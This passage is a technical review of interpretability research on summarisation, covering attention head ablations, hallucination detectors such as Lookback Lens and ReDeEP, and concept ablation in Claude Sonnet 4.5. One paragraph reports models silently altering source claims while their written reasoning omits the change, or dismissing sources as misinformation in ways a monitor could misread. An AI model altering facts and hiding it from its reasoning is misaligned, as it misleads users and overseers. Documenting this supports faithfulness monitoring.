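Earlier work had shown that attention can be misleading in summarisation. *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?* (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019) examined a transformer with four encoder layers and four decoder layers, trained on CNN/DailyMail. Some heads seemed to specialise in places, people or organisations. But when the researchers retrained the same architecture from different random starting weights, the heads specialised differently. The second model had no head for places, although its ROUGE scores were almost the same.

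*Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) tested which heads mattered by removing them. Removing any single head made no statistically significant difference to ROUGE-1, except for one head that the designers had trained to copy words from the article. The researchers then trained the model with a penalty on every head it kept. This eliminated 34 of the 64 heads they studied, including the one for places, but ROUGE-1 fell only from 38.76 to 38.67 (out of 100). All the heads that attended to neighbouring words remained. These heads are easy to interpret, but their function has no obvious connection with choosing important content.

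The group also tested whether more focused attention makes heads more important, which bears on Mishra's entropy result. They replaced softmax with a function that can set attention weights to exactly zero. The heads became more specialised, and removing any one of nine heads now had a significant effect. Yet the group could remove even more heads than before, 43 of 64, with a ROUGE-1 of 38.45. More focused attention may therefore increase the effect of removing a single head without making that head essential.

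The head for places may still have contributed to the summaries despite these results. The model kept training as it lost heads, so the remaining heads could have learned to do what that head did. ROUGE could also miss the damage, because one wrong town in a summary of 56 tokens barely changes the score. A better test would be to remove the head and count the place errors in the summary.

The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) likewise concludes that attention patterns alone cannot establish what a model relies on, and recommends intervening on heads instead.

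### How models choose what to include

A causal account of summarisation would need separate tests of how a model selects content, compresses it and rewords it, and of what makes it stop, because a change in ROUGE could come from any of these. Experiments that removed concepts from Claude Sonnet 4.5 provide causal evidence from a production model, but much of what researchers know about selection comes from observing model behaviour.

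Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, measured the importance of information by asking 13 models for summaries of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. They assumed that a model with less space drops the least important information first. For each type of document they compiled questions, such as which condition a clinical trial treated, and split the answer given in the full document into separate claims. A summary's score on a question is the share of those claims that it supports.

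The models prioritised information in a clear order, which was very stable across repeated runs, with an average correlation of 0.98. In summaries of clinical trials, the focus of the study and the condition it treated appeared even at 10 words, while the study design and statistical significance mostly appeared at 100 words or more.

But the models could not describe these priorities well. When Trienes and colleagues asked them to rate the questions by importance, the ratings had an average correlation of only 0.33 with what the summaries included. Studying a model's behaviour is therefore a better way to learn its priorities than asking it.

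The summaries matched experts' ratings even less well, with an average correlation of 0.24. All three physicians gave the statistical results of a trial the highest rating, 5, but the rating implied by the summaries was 2.5. The correlation between experts' own ratings ranged from 0.16 for astrophysics to 0.60 for meetings, so the models have no single human standard to match.

Interpretability researchers could look for a model's stable order of priorities in its activations by training a probe to predict the length of the shortest summary that includes a given fact. They could then change the activations along the direction the probe finds and see whether the fact drops out of the summary. The position of the fact would need to vary across articles, so that the probe could not succeed by detecting first sentences.

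So far the internal evidence is less direct. *Attention Flows* (2026) had models summarise novels and matched each summary sentence to a chapter. In Qwen 3.5 9B, the matching chapter received the most attention 63% of the time, though less often in longer novels. This is well above chance, but it is only a correlation, and the study averaged attention over all layers, which hides what individual heads do.

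Steering offers some causal evidence. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, found that steering vectors could shift which topic a summary focused on, but strong steering also caused repetition and factual hallucinations. Prompting preserved summary quality but gave weaker control, and combining prompting with moderate steering worked best. Like other steering results, this does not show how the model selects content on its own.

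### Stopping, compressing and rewording

Stopping may be the easiest of these abilities to study. A model ends its summary by producing a special token, so researchers can track that token's logit as they track the logit for "German" in factual recall.

Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, studied length in summaries of single sentences. They trained a small network to estimate, from a model's activations, how many tokens the model had written. Using the attention output of the second layer of Llama 2 7B, the network accounted for 95% to 99% of the variance in this number. This alone is weak evidence, because a transformer has to keep track of word positions anyway.

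The researchers therefore also changed the activations. In Llama 2 13B, they multiplied the ten units that carried the most information about length by −10, and a summary about a footballer grew from 7 words to 19. Changing the ten least informative units had no effect. Similar changes affected length in translation and storytelling, so this mechanism is not specific to summarisation. In models with grouped-query attention, a design in which heads share some of their weights, the intervention worked only after the researchers fine-tuned the model.

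The footballer example also shows why the tests need to be separate. The 7-word summary was "Armenian midfielder may miss match against Russia". The 19-word version named the player and added that a technical director had told reporters the news. The intervention was meant to change length, but it also changed which facts the summary included. A test of compression would need to keep the facts the same and check whether the model expresses them in fewer words.

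Rewording was easier to inspect in older systems. The summariser in *Get To The Point* had a built-in switch between copying a word from the article and generating one from its vocabulary. At test time, the switch gave generation an average weight of only 0.17, and the system copied whole sentences 35% of the time. GPT-2 has no such switch, so researchers would have to test whether it has learned an equivalent. They could do this with two articles that report the same events in different words. Patching a component involved in rewording should change the summary's phrasing but not its facts.

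Even careful causal tests may not single out one circuit. CircuitKIT ran six circuit-finding algorithms on GPT-2 small, the model Mishra used, for the task of completing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. One algorithm found a circuit that reproduced the behaviour almost completely in two causal tests. Yet the circuit's 15 highest-ranked components included none of the 15 attention heads in the circuit earlier researchers had described. Summarisation leaves far more room for alternative circuits than this task, which has a one-word answer.

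### Names that remain after anonymisation

*Mechanistic Auditing of Privacy Retention in LLM Summarization* (Begum, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Texas at Arlington, is a well-controlled test of one narrow part of summarisation. Begum had two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters summarise CNN/DailyMail articles and replace a person's name with the placeholder "PERSON". When the models wrote the placeholder, a linear method could still recover the real name from their activations.

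Begum then removed the information about identity from the activation that each model used for its prediction. The models could still produce the placeholder, so they did not need the name there. To check that the method had removed something important, Begum applied the same intervention when the models had to write the real name, and their predictions became much worse. Mishra's study has no equivalent check.

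The result also raises a privacy concern. Some systems split a model's computation between several parties or expose its activations for safety audits. Anyone with access to those activations might be able to recover a name that never appears in the summary.

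## Detecting unsupported claims in summaries

A detector for unfaithful summaries needs only a measurement that differs between supported and unsupported claims, not a full account of how models summarise. The measurement can come from the model's activations or from the text alone.

Strong models still add unsupported claims to summaries fairly often. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the latest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% on a summarisation leaderboard in October 2026. Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

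The leaderboard belongs to Vectara, which sells hallucination detection. Vectara asks each model to summarise more than 7,700 articles using only what the article says, without inferring anything. A detection model scores each summary between 0 and 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, meaning a faithfulness error. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, excluding articles the model declined to summarise.

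These rates are for whole summaries, so they can't be compared with the rate of about 6% that Ding and colleagues found for GPT-5's sentences. If each sentence in a five-sentence summary independently had a 2% chance of being unsupported, 9.6% of summaries would contain at least one unsupported sentence. The detection model also makes mistakes. If it wrongly failed 5% of faithful summaries, a model whose summaries were all faithful would still have a rate of 5%. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which describes the original version of the leaderboard, both trained detectors and language models acting as judges still struggle to identify hallucinations.

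Human ratings also suggest that the problem is real. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues had crowd workers rate summaries by humans and five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without telling them which was which. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for faithfulness and informativeness, although the raters found the GPT and Claude summaries more coherent. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), a single annotator scored 51 summaries of clinical trials on six aspects of faithfulness, and the models did worst on unsupported claims.

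### Lookback Lens

While writing a summary, a model can attend to the article or to the words it has already written. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, suspected that the balance between the two would help to predict faithfulness errors. For each attention head and each new token, they calculated

lookback ratio = A_source / (A_source + A_new)

where A_source is the head's average attention to a token of the source and A_new is its average attention to a token the model has already written. Suppose the source has 150 tokens and the model has written 50. If a head gives each source token 0.6% of its attention on average and each new token 0.2%, the ratio is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The source gets 90% of the attention in total, but averaging per token prevents it from dominating just because it is longer.

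Llama 2 7B Chat, the main model in the study, has 1,024 heads, so every token it writes has 1,024 ratios. The researchers averaged each head's ratios over a passage to get a vector v, then trained a linear classifier:

p(supported) = σ(w·v + b)

The training data came from 1,000 CNN/DailyMail summaries and 2,655 answers to questions about supplied documents. GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages. In a check of 70 summaries, people agreed with its judgements 97% of the time. By GPT-4o's labels, only 49.6% of the model's summaries were free of errors.

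Chuang and colleagues compared their detector with a classifier trained on the residual stream and with an existing text-only model that judges whether one text supports another. The table gives the AUROC for each. The two internal detectors were trained on one task and tested on the other, which is harder than testing on new examples of the same task. The first two columns show results for passages that GPT-4o had marked out, and the last two show results for windows of eight tokens, which can mix supported and unsupported words.

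| Detector | Summaries, marked passages | Answers, marked passages | Summaries, windows | Answers, windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.853 | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.660 |
| Residual stream, layer 28 | 0.836 | 0.847 | 0.577 | 0.588 |
| Text-only model | 0.766 | 0.586 | 0.571 | 0.618 |

Across tasks, the attention ratios were clearly better than the residual stream only on windows. Within a single task, the residual stream classifier did better, reaching about 0.97 on windows compared with about 0.86 for Lookback Lens. The residual stream contains far more information, much of it specific to the training task, which may be why its classifier transferred less well. An AUROC of 0.66 is still low for a detector that has to work while the model is writing, without passages marked out in advance.

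*LEMON* (2026), a more recent detector based on attention maps, describes the underlying idea as a simple rule that a token is more likely to be a hallucination if the model mainly attended to its own earlier words while producing it. The classifier trained by Chuang and colleagues is more complicated, because some heads have negative weights, so more attention to the source by those heads counts as a sign of an unsupported claim. They suggest that these heads keep the summary consistent with itself. Using only the 100 heads with the most positive weights gave an AUROC of 0.754 on summaries, and the 100 with the most negative weights gave 0.744. The 100 heads with the largest weights of either sign gave 0.828, close to the result for all heads. As with H-neurons, the signal is spread over many components.

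### Choosing among continuations

A detector that runs while the model is writing can also influence what it writes. Chuang and colleagues had the model sample eight continuations of eight tokens each, scored them with Lookback Lens, and continued from the highest-scoring one. They tested this on 1,000 articles from XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries, using a detector trained only on CNN/DailyMail. GPT-4o judged 58.6% of the resulting summaries to be correct, compared with 49.0% for ordinary generation. In one case, ordinary generation produced a sum of money that was not in the article, and Lookback Lens gave low scores to continuations with such errors.

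Choosing among the sampled continuations with the residual stream classifiers gave only 47.5% to 48.9%, so sampling several continuations does not explain the improvement by itself. But the text-only model did as well as Lookback Lens, at 59.0%, and did better with continuations of 16 tokens (62.1% against 57.7%), though it was trained on about 731,000 labelled examples, compared with about 1,000 for Lookback Lens. No detector can help if all eight continuations contain an error, and generating them takes extra time.

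The researchers also applied the detector to Llama 2 13B Chat, which has 1,600 heads that do not correspond one-to-one with those of the smaller model. They ran the 13B model on text the 7B model had written and fitted a linear regression to predict the 7B ratios from the 13B ones. The 7B classifier could then use the predicted ratios without further training. On marked passages in summaries, its AUROC was 0.735, compared with 0.840 for a classifier trained on the 13B model itself. It also improved the 13B model's XSum summaries by 3.2 percentage points. The classifier therefore transferred to a limited extent between two models of the same family, but it did not significantly improve generation when the task changed as well.

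### Separating the document from memory

A lookback ratio shows where a head attends, but not how the model uses the information. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, tried to measure this more directly, with separate scores for the model's use of the document and of its parametric knowledge. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Their main data came from RAGTruth, a collection of responses with unsupported claims marked by hand. It covers question answering, writing text from structured data, and news summaries.

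The external context score concerns copying heads. For each token the model writes, the researchers take the 10% of document tokens to which a head attends most and average their vectors from the last layer. They compare this average, e, with the last-layer vector x at the current position:

external context score = (e·x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖)

The score is the cosine similarity of the vectors e and x, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If e is (3, 4) and x is (4, 3), the score is 24/25, or 0.96. If x is (4, −3) instead, the score is 0.

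The parametric knowledge score concerns MLPs. The researchers apply the logit lens just before and just after a layer's MLP, which gives two probability distributions over the next word, P and Q. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

If the MLP leaves the prediction unchanged, the score is 0. If it lowers the probability of "Rome" from 80% to 20% and raises that of "Paris" from 20% to 80%, the score is about 0.19.

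The second score is a questionable measure of memory. The divergence is symmetric, so an MLP that moves the prediction from "Paris" to "Rome" gets the same 0.19, even if "Rome" is the document's answer. An MLP that only resolves a grammatical choice can also score highly. Sun and colleagues call both scores proxies that may be inexact.

ReDeEP combines the two scores for each token and averages the result over the response:

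hallucination score = α × (sum of parametric knowledge scores) − β × (sum of external context scores)

The first sum runs over selected MLPs in later layers, the second over selected copying heads, and α and β are positive weights. In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average external context score in supported responses than in unsupported ones. The later MLPs had higher parametric knowledge scores in unsupported responses.

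To test whether these components have a causal role, the researchers replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five late MLPs by ten. Both changes reduced the probability of supported responses more than the same changes to nearby heads and MLPs did. The model therefore seems to need these components to write supported text normally. But the researchers measured the probability of existing supported responses, which could also fall because the changes damaged the model, without any increase in unsupported claims.

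### Results on RAGTruth

The table compares AUROCs on RAGTruth with those of the best earlier methods, using Sun and colleagues' classification. Some of those methods read the model's activations, and others check the response against the document.

| Model | ReDeEP, by token | ReDeEP, by chunk | Best using activations | Best checking the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.716 | 0.729 |
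| Llama 2 13B | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.800 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.752 | 0.729 | 0.709 | 0.678 |

ReDeEP came first for every model, though by less than 0.02 for both Llama 2 models. The chunk version compares longer stretches of the response and document, using a separate text-embedding model to measure their similarity, so its success is only partly evidence that reading activations helps detect unsupported claims. The results also combine all three tasks, so they do not show how well the method works on summaries alone.

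The scores may also partly reflect how familiar the model is with the subject. When Llama 2 7B could answer a question correctly without the document, its copying heads had higher external context scores and its late MLPs had lower parametric knowledge scores than in unsupported responses. The scores might therefore make a faithful summary of an unfamiliar subject seem more likely to be unsupported than an equally faithful summary of a familiar one.

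The researchers turned the detector into an intervention called AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN). Whenever a token's hallucination score exceeds a threshold, AARF amplifies the copying heads and weakens the late MLPs. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare responses produced with and without AARF, and the results somewhat favoured AARF. This is better evidence than the noise experiment that the components influence faithfulness, but it relies on a single language model as judge.

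*SEReDeEP* (2025) extends this approach by adding semantic entropy to the separation of what the model draws from the document and what it draws from memory. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends it with SAE features, which could make a warning easier to interpret than a sum of head and MLP scores if the features are labelled correctly.

### Checkers that read only the text

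A text-only checker judges whether a document supports a claim. It works on summaries by any model, including models whose activations are unavailable. These checkers have improved considerably since the Lookback Lens experiments. The standard comparison is LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, whose test set has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, including RAGTruth and summaries from CNN/DailyMail and XSum.

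The performance measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported ones it rejects. In November 2026, the best published system, nimble-v4-max, averaged 79.5% over the 11 datasets and scored 90.5% on RAGTruth. For a detector that gives only yes-or-no answers, AUROC equals balanced accuracy if ties count as half. The RAGTruth score therefore corresponds to an AUROC of 0.905, well above ReDeEP's 0.73 to 0.82. This comparison is rough because ReDeEP judged whole responses from three Llama models, while the checker judged separate claims. A fair test would run both on the same claims, but these figures do not suggest that looking inside a model is currently the more accurate way to find unsupported claims.

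Full-length news summaries remain hard for text-only checkers. On the CNN/DailyMail part of the benchmark, where only 57 of 558 claims are unsupported, the six systems with the highest overall averages before GauntletScore had balanced accuracies of 63.9% to 67.8%. GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson developed and sell, scored 76.5%. It breaks each claim into parts, asks up to three models about them, and accepts a contradiction only if two models agree. It caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims, while one of its component models caught 21 when used alone. Much of the gain came from reading a summary one sentence at a time, which helped isolate a single wrong detail in otherwise correct text.

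The score is uncertain (95% interval: 69.8% to 83.0%) because there were so few unsupported claims. Their rarity also makes GauntletScore's flags less reliable. It wrongly rejected about 25 of the 501 supported claims (5%), so only 57% of the claims it flagged were unsupported.

Like the probes for long answers, internal detectors add little computation when they monitor the model that is writing, whereas GauntletScore needed its slowest model for about four claims in five. Internal detectors can also intervene before the model finishes a sentence. An internal detector can instead serve as a text checker for another model's output, using the reading model's activations in place of its written verdict. The 13B experiment used attention ratios from a model reading another model's text, and the probes that Obeso and colleagues trained also worked on other models' text.

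Asking a model to write out its reasoning before it summarises is a less reliable way to detect errors. Zahraei and colleagues tested this with documents that contradict what models accept as true, and found that it reduced the share of faithful summaries from 69.6% to 54.3% in Llama 3.1 70B. When GPT-4o changed a claim, its reasoning was most often about structure or style and did not mention the change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often argued that the source was misinformation, which a monitor could notice but might mistake for appropriate caution.

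### Claims that detectors misjudge

A model can attend to the right passage and still misreport it. Sun and colleagues took unsupported responses by Llama 2 7B, found the passage that received the most attention while the model wrote the error, and asked GPT-4o whether that passage revealed the conflict. It did in 77.5% of cases, so the model had usually located the relevant information but failed to use it correctly. If an article says that one company sued another and the summary reverses the two, both names come from the right sentence, and a detector that relies on attention may miss the error. Such errors are common in practice. Swapped sides and wrong times or quantities were among the mistakes that GauntletScore caught and its component model missed.

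ReDeEP's context score was meant to address this problem, but it relies on cosine similarity, which measures how alike two vectors are, not whether one statement follows from the other. "The company will pay" and "The company will not pay" share most of their words, so their vectors may be very similar even though the statements contradict each other.

Detectors can also make the opposite mistake and flag a good paraphrase. A sentence such as "The talks made little progress" may be a fair conclusion from a dozen paragraphs, none of which contains those words. ReDeEP uses only the 10% of document tokens with the most attention at each step, so it can miss evidence that is spread more widely. Lookback Lens might also give a low score to a sentence that depends heavily on the one before it. Text-only checkers have trouble with paraphrases too. The XSum claims paraphrase heavily, and GauntletScore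 accepted only 65% of the supported ones. In a sample of its errors on claims from Wikipedia, it had often rejected a fair paraphrase or flagged a trivial missing detail.

An unsupported claim may be true and useful. Liu and colleagues compared human and model summaries of scientific papers, written for a general audience under instructions that invited explanations of technical terms. The human summaries scored below the average of the five models when checked only against the source, but not when checked against outside knowledge. The researchers attribute this to human writers adding context deliberately, whereas models more often invent it. A detector that checks claims only against the source would penalise both deliberately added context and invented claims.

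The instructions determine whether adding a true fact from outside the document is a mistake. Vectara's prompt forbids outside knowledge, so any such addition breaks its rules. In a summary for general readers, the user may want the addition, and the detector would need a second check against outside sources to distinguish a helpful explanation from an invention. That check would create a problem when the document is wrong, because a faithful summary has to repeat the document's errors. ReDeEP offers little guidance here, since Sun and colleagues studied only accurate and relevant documents.

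## Removing verbalisable concepts from Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested which abilities Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large production model from Anthropic, would lose if they removed the concepts it was most disposed to put into words at each point in a text. Sonnet could still extract answers from a passage, but it became much worse at summarising and at answering trivia questions. This experiment intervened on a finished model, whereas the GPT-2 study looked at what changed during fine-tuning.

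### The Jacobian lens

The researchers found these concepts with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap also used to translate Llama's neurons into words. The J-lens refines the logit lens, whose output is often unreadable in earlier layers, by first converting the activation into the last layer's coordinates.

To work out the conversion, the researchers measured the effects of small changes. Let h_ℓ,t be the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. Adding a small vector δ to it changes the final residual stream at position t′ by approximately

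(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The derivative is a Jacobian matrix, which lists how much each number in the final vector changes for a small change in each number of the earlier one. It differs from prompt to prompt. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens, over all positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

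(In Sonnet 4.5 they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the results noisier.) They then applied the unembedding matrix W_U and the model's usual rescaling:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The result is a ranked list of every token in the vocabulary. If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, the method would be the same as the logit lens.

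Averaging over contexts separates what a direction generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one context. Suppose a small push along a direction raises the logit of "spider" by 1 in each of three contexts, but changes the logit of "eight" by 3, −2 and −1. The averages are 1 and 0, so the lens associates the direction with "spider". Counting effects on later positions also helps, because a model may use a concept long before it writes the word for it, or without ever writing it.

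The lists are mostly noise in the first third of Sonnet's layers, and in the last few they only predict the next token. The interesting layers lie between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model.

### The J-space

Every token has its own direction in the residual stream, given by a row of W_U J_ℓ. There are more tokens than dimensions, so with no limit on their number these directions could probably be combined to reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore defined the J-space as the set of vectors of the form

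c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + … + c_k v_k, with every c_i ≥ 0

where the v_i are word directions and k is usually at most 25. Unlike an ordinary subspace, this set does not always contain the sum of two of its members, because two vectors that use 25 different words each may add up to one that needs 50. The researchers settled on about 25 because, in the middle layers, further word directions typically improved the approximation less than random directions did.

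The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, so most of what the residual stream carries lies outside J-space, including a good deal of information about grammar and formatting.

### Turning a spider into an ant

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Sonnet answers "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens lists it in the middle layers. To test whether Sonnet uses it, the researchers exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation h:

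c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(c_swapped − c)

The columns of V are the two word directions, and V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which accounts for any overlap between the directions. If the coordinates c are 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", the swap makes them 1 for "spider" and 5 for "ant". It doesn't change anything at right angles to the two directions. After this swap at every token position, Sonnet answered "6".

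The researchers repeated the test on 50 two-hop questions, which require an unstated intermediate fact, and picked each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the top prediction in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps resemble the earlier replacement of Texas with California in an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they don't need a trained dictionary of features.

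Swapping "spider" for "ant" might change the answer only because the "ant" direction already contains some of "6". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. If the concept swap worked only by inserting the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth, but the concept swap took effect about 17% earlier. This is good evidence that Sonnet uses the intermediate concept "spider" to find the number of legs.

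A further test compared the J-space with the rest of the activation. For 90 two-hop questions, the researchers computed a vector for the intermediate concept from average activations on prompts that imply it, without using the lens. Only 10% to 15% of that vector's variance was in the J-space, but swapping the J-space part redirected 61% of the answers, while swapping the remainder redirected 28%. When they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, swapping the remainder redirected only 6%.

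### Fourteen tasks with the strongest directions removed

Next, Gurnee and colleagues removed many concepts at once. At each token position, they found the ten word directions with the strongest activation and set the residual stream's component along each to zero. They skipped the direction for any token among the ten most likely next tokens in a normal run, to avoid deleting the word the model was about to write. They tested light, medium and heavy versions of this intervention, which differed in the range of layers covered.

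The heavy version reduced accuracy on the two-hop questions almost to zero. Predictions of ordinary text changed much less at most positions. The table groups the fourteen tasks by how Sonnet's scores changed.

| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even in the heavy version | MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), SQuAD (extracting an answer from a passage), sentiment, finding the odd one out, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English |
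| Well below the score of unablated Haiku 4.5 | Summarisation, TriviaQA, two-hop questions, translation, analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, writing sonnets |
| Much smaller when the model writes out its steps | GSM8K (mathematical word problems), with and without written reasoning |

Haiku is a smaller model, so the second row shows a serious loss. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that on GSM8K the model doesn't have to hold intermediate results in the J-space because it writes them down.

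They interpret the first two rows as showing that Sonnet can still read, classify and extract text without these concepts, but can no longer form an abstract description of the context and write something that depends on it. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache describe the result similarly, as a selective loss of flexible reasoning, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic commissioned. They helped develop the theory behind the paper's title, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. Whether Claude has such a workspace is a separate question from whether it needs these concepts to summarise.

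### Damage from the ablation itself

Removing part of an activation can harm a model whatever that part represents. Gurnee and colleagues controlled for this on the two-hop questions and ordinary text by removing random directions over the medium range of layers. For the fourteen tasks, they compared the ablated model with unablated Haiku, which shows how large the losses are but not whether they are specific to the J-space.

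Removing random directions is also a fair control only if it removes a similar amount of the vector. In a residual stream with 5,000 dimensions, ten random directions would account for an average of 0.2% of a vector's squared length. The ten strongest word directions would account for far more, because the researchers choose them for their strength.

They did match the size of the disturbance in a different experiment, in which Claude models described their stream of consciousness. Removing the J-space directions sharply reduced language about experience in three models, while other disturbances of the same size left it near its normal level. So at least one effect on open-ended writing is specific to the J-space. But that experiment removed the directions from only the first third of the relevant layers, because removing them from later layers tended to make the responses less coherent.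 Some of the loss in summarisation could therefore be a loss of coherence.

### Whether summaries need a description of the context

The best support for the interpretation comes from ordinary text. When the ablation changed Sonnet's next word, the normal prediction had often depended on something the text implied, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The ablated model stayed fluent but chose a more generic continuation. A summariser with the same problem might write fluently but choose the wrong content.

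An alternative explanation, that errors accumulate over tokens, may account for some of the fall in summarisation but fits the other results poorly. If the ablation left each token with a 99% chance of being acceptable, a three-token answer would be acceptable throughout 97% of the time, but a 60-token summary only about 55% of the time. Yet performance also fell on trivia and two-hop questions, which have short answers. On GSM8K, the longer responses, with written steps, were less impaired than the short ones. Sonnet could also still write coherent stories, only slightly worse than normal, when the researchers ablated the first third of the relevant layers.

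Another explanation fits the table equally well. In the tasks that held up, the model mostly chooses among options or copies words from the prompt, whereas the tasks where performance dropped require words that the prompt does not supply. Extraction may still work because copying heads can deliver the answer, and summaries may get worse because they require new wording, whether or not the model has an overall description of the article.

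One experiment suggests that producing new words does not always require the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, Sonnet named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Results were similar for eight passages. The model seems to have another way to use a text's language when it only has to continue the text. But this experiment swapped one concept, and removing ten at every position is a much larger intervention.

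A direct test would be to have the ablated model pick the most important sentence in an article. As in SQuAD, the answer is already in the text, but choosing it requires some understanding of the whole article. A drop in performance would support the idea that the J-space carries a description of the context. If performance did not drop, the model's trouble with summaries would more likely come from writing them.

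A single score for a summary cannot show whether the ablated model selected the wrong facts, added unsupported ones or wrote clumsy sentences. If the score is ROUGE, some of the drop could come from rewording alone. Counting omissions and unsupported claims separately would show much more about faithfulness.

### Why trivia suffers if recall is automatic

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that do not need the J-space "automatic", and give one-step factual recall as an example. This is consistent with the MMLU score, which hardly changed, but not with the TriviaQA score, which fell below Haiku's even though TriviaQA also tests factual knowledge.

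Part of the difference may be that MMLU supplies the possible answers. A model that can no longer produce "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia may still recognise it in a list of four cities. Trivia questions also often describe their subject instead of naming it. "Which river flows through Mozart's birthplace?" is a two-hop question, because the model must identify Salzburg before it can find the river.

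The ablation may also delete facts that the model has already recalled. Nanda's contribution to the commentary uses the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model has already retrieved "basketball" by the end of the name, which is the enrichment step of the three-stage account. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan", so the rule that spares likely next tokens would not apply. If "basketball" were among the ten strongest directions there, the ablation would remove it before attention could carry it to the end of the prompt.

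One could test this by ablating only the tokens of the name, and then only the last token of the prompt. If the explanation is right, ablating the name should do more damage, at least for facts that the model looks up early.

Another experiment in the same study gives more direct evidence that one-step recall can use the J-space. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China" in the J-space on prompts such as "the capital of France is", Sonnet gave China's capital, language and continent instead. Of the 48 country swaps, 42 worked. Swaps of months and animals worked less often, and none of the 48 swaps of number words worked. In total, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101.

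A successful swap shows only that recall can use a word direction. The ablation tests whether recall needs such directions, and the fall in the TriviaQA score suggests that much ordinary recall depends on the J-space in some way. Gurnee and colleagues accept that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. They also suggest that "automatic" could simply mean that a task does not depend on the J-space, and by that definition answering trivia questions is not automatic.

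### Concepts without a word of their own

The lens has directions only for single tokens, so it shows "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". This is a serious gap for research on factual recall because many names also consist of several tokens.

The researchers tried to fill this gap with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that end just before the word would appear. They averaged the model's activations at those points and adjusted the average to isolate what was distinctive about that word. When they used the resulting directions to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, the model changed its answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not produce that change. The template lens has its own faults, and sometimes shows the final answer too early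 instead of the intermediate concept.

The gap matters most for the tasks whose scores stayed stable. SQuAD and MMLU may rely on concepts with longer names, which the ablation would leave partly in place, so their stable scores are weak evidence that these tasks need no verbalisable concepts. The gap does not explain why scores fell on summarisation and TriviaQA, unless the removed directions were inaccurate and also contained other information. Nanda expects such errors to matter more when researchers change activations than when they only read them.

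### Replications on open models

Outside researchers can use the J-lens on any model whose weights they have. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a small test on Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens ranked "Spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens did not show "spider" until after layer 26. The test replicates the reading but not the swap.

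Nanda and two colleagues tested more of the claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens built from 25 prompts. Swapping the concept the model was about to report had weak but positive effects, and they replicated the multilingual results. They could not replicate the experiments on rhyme planning and arithmetic, which they think may be due to their own mistakes or to a weaker model.

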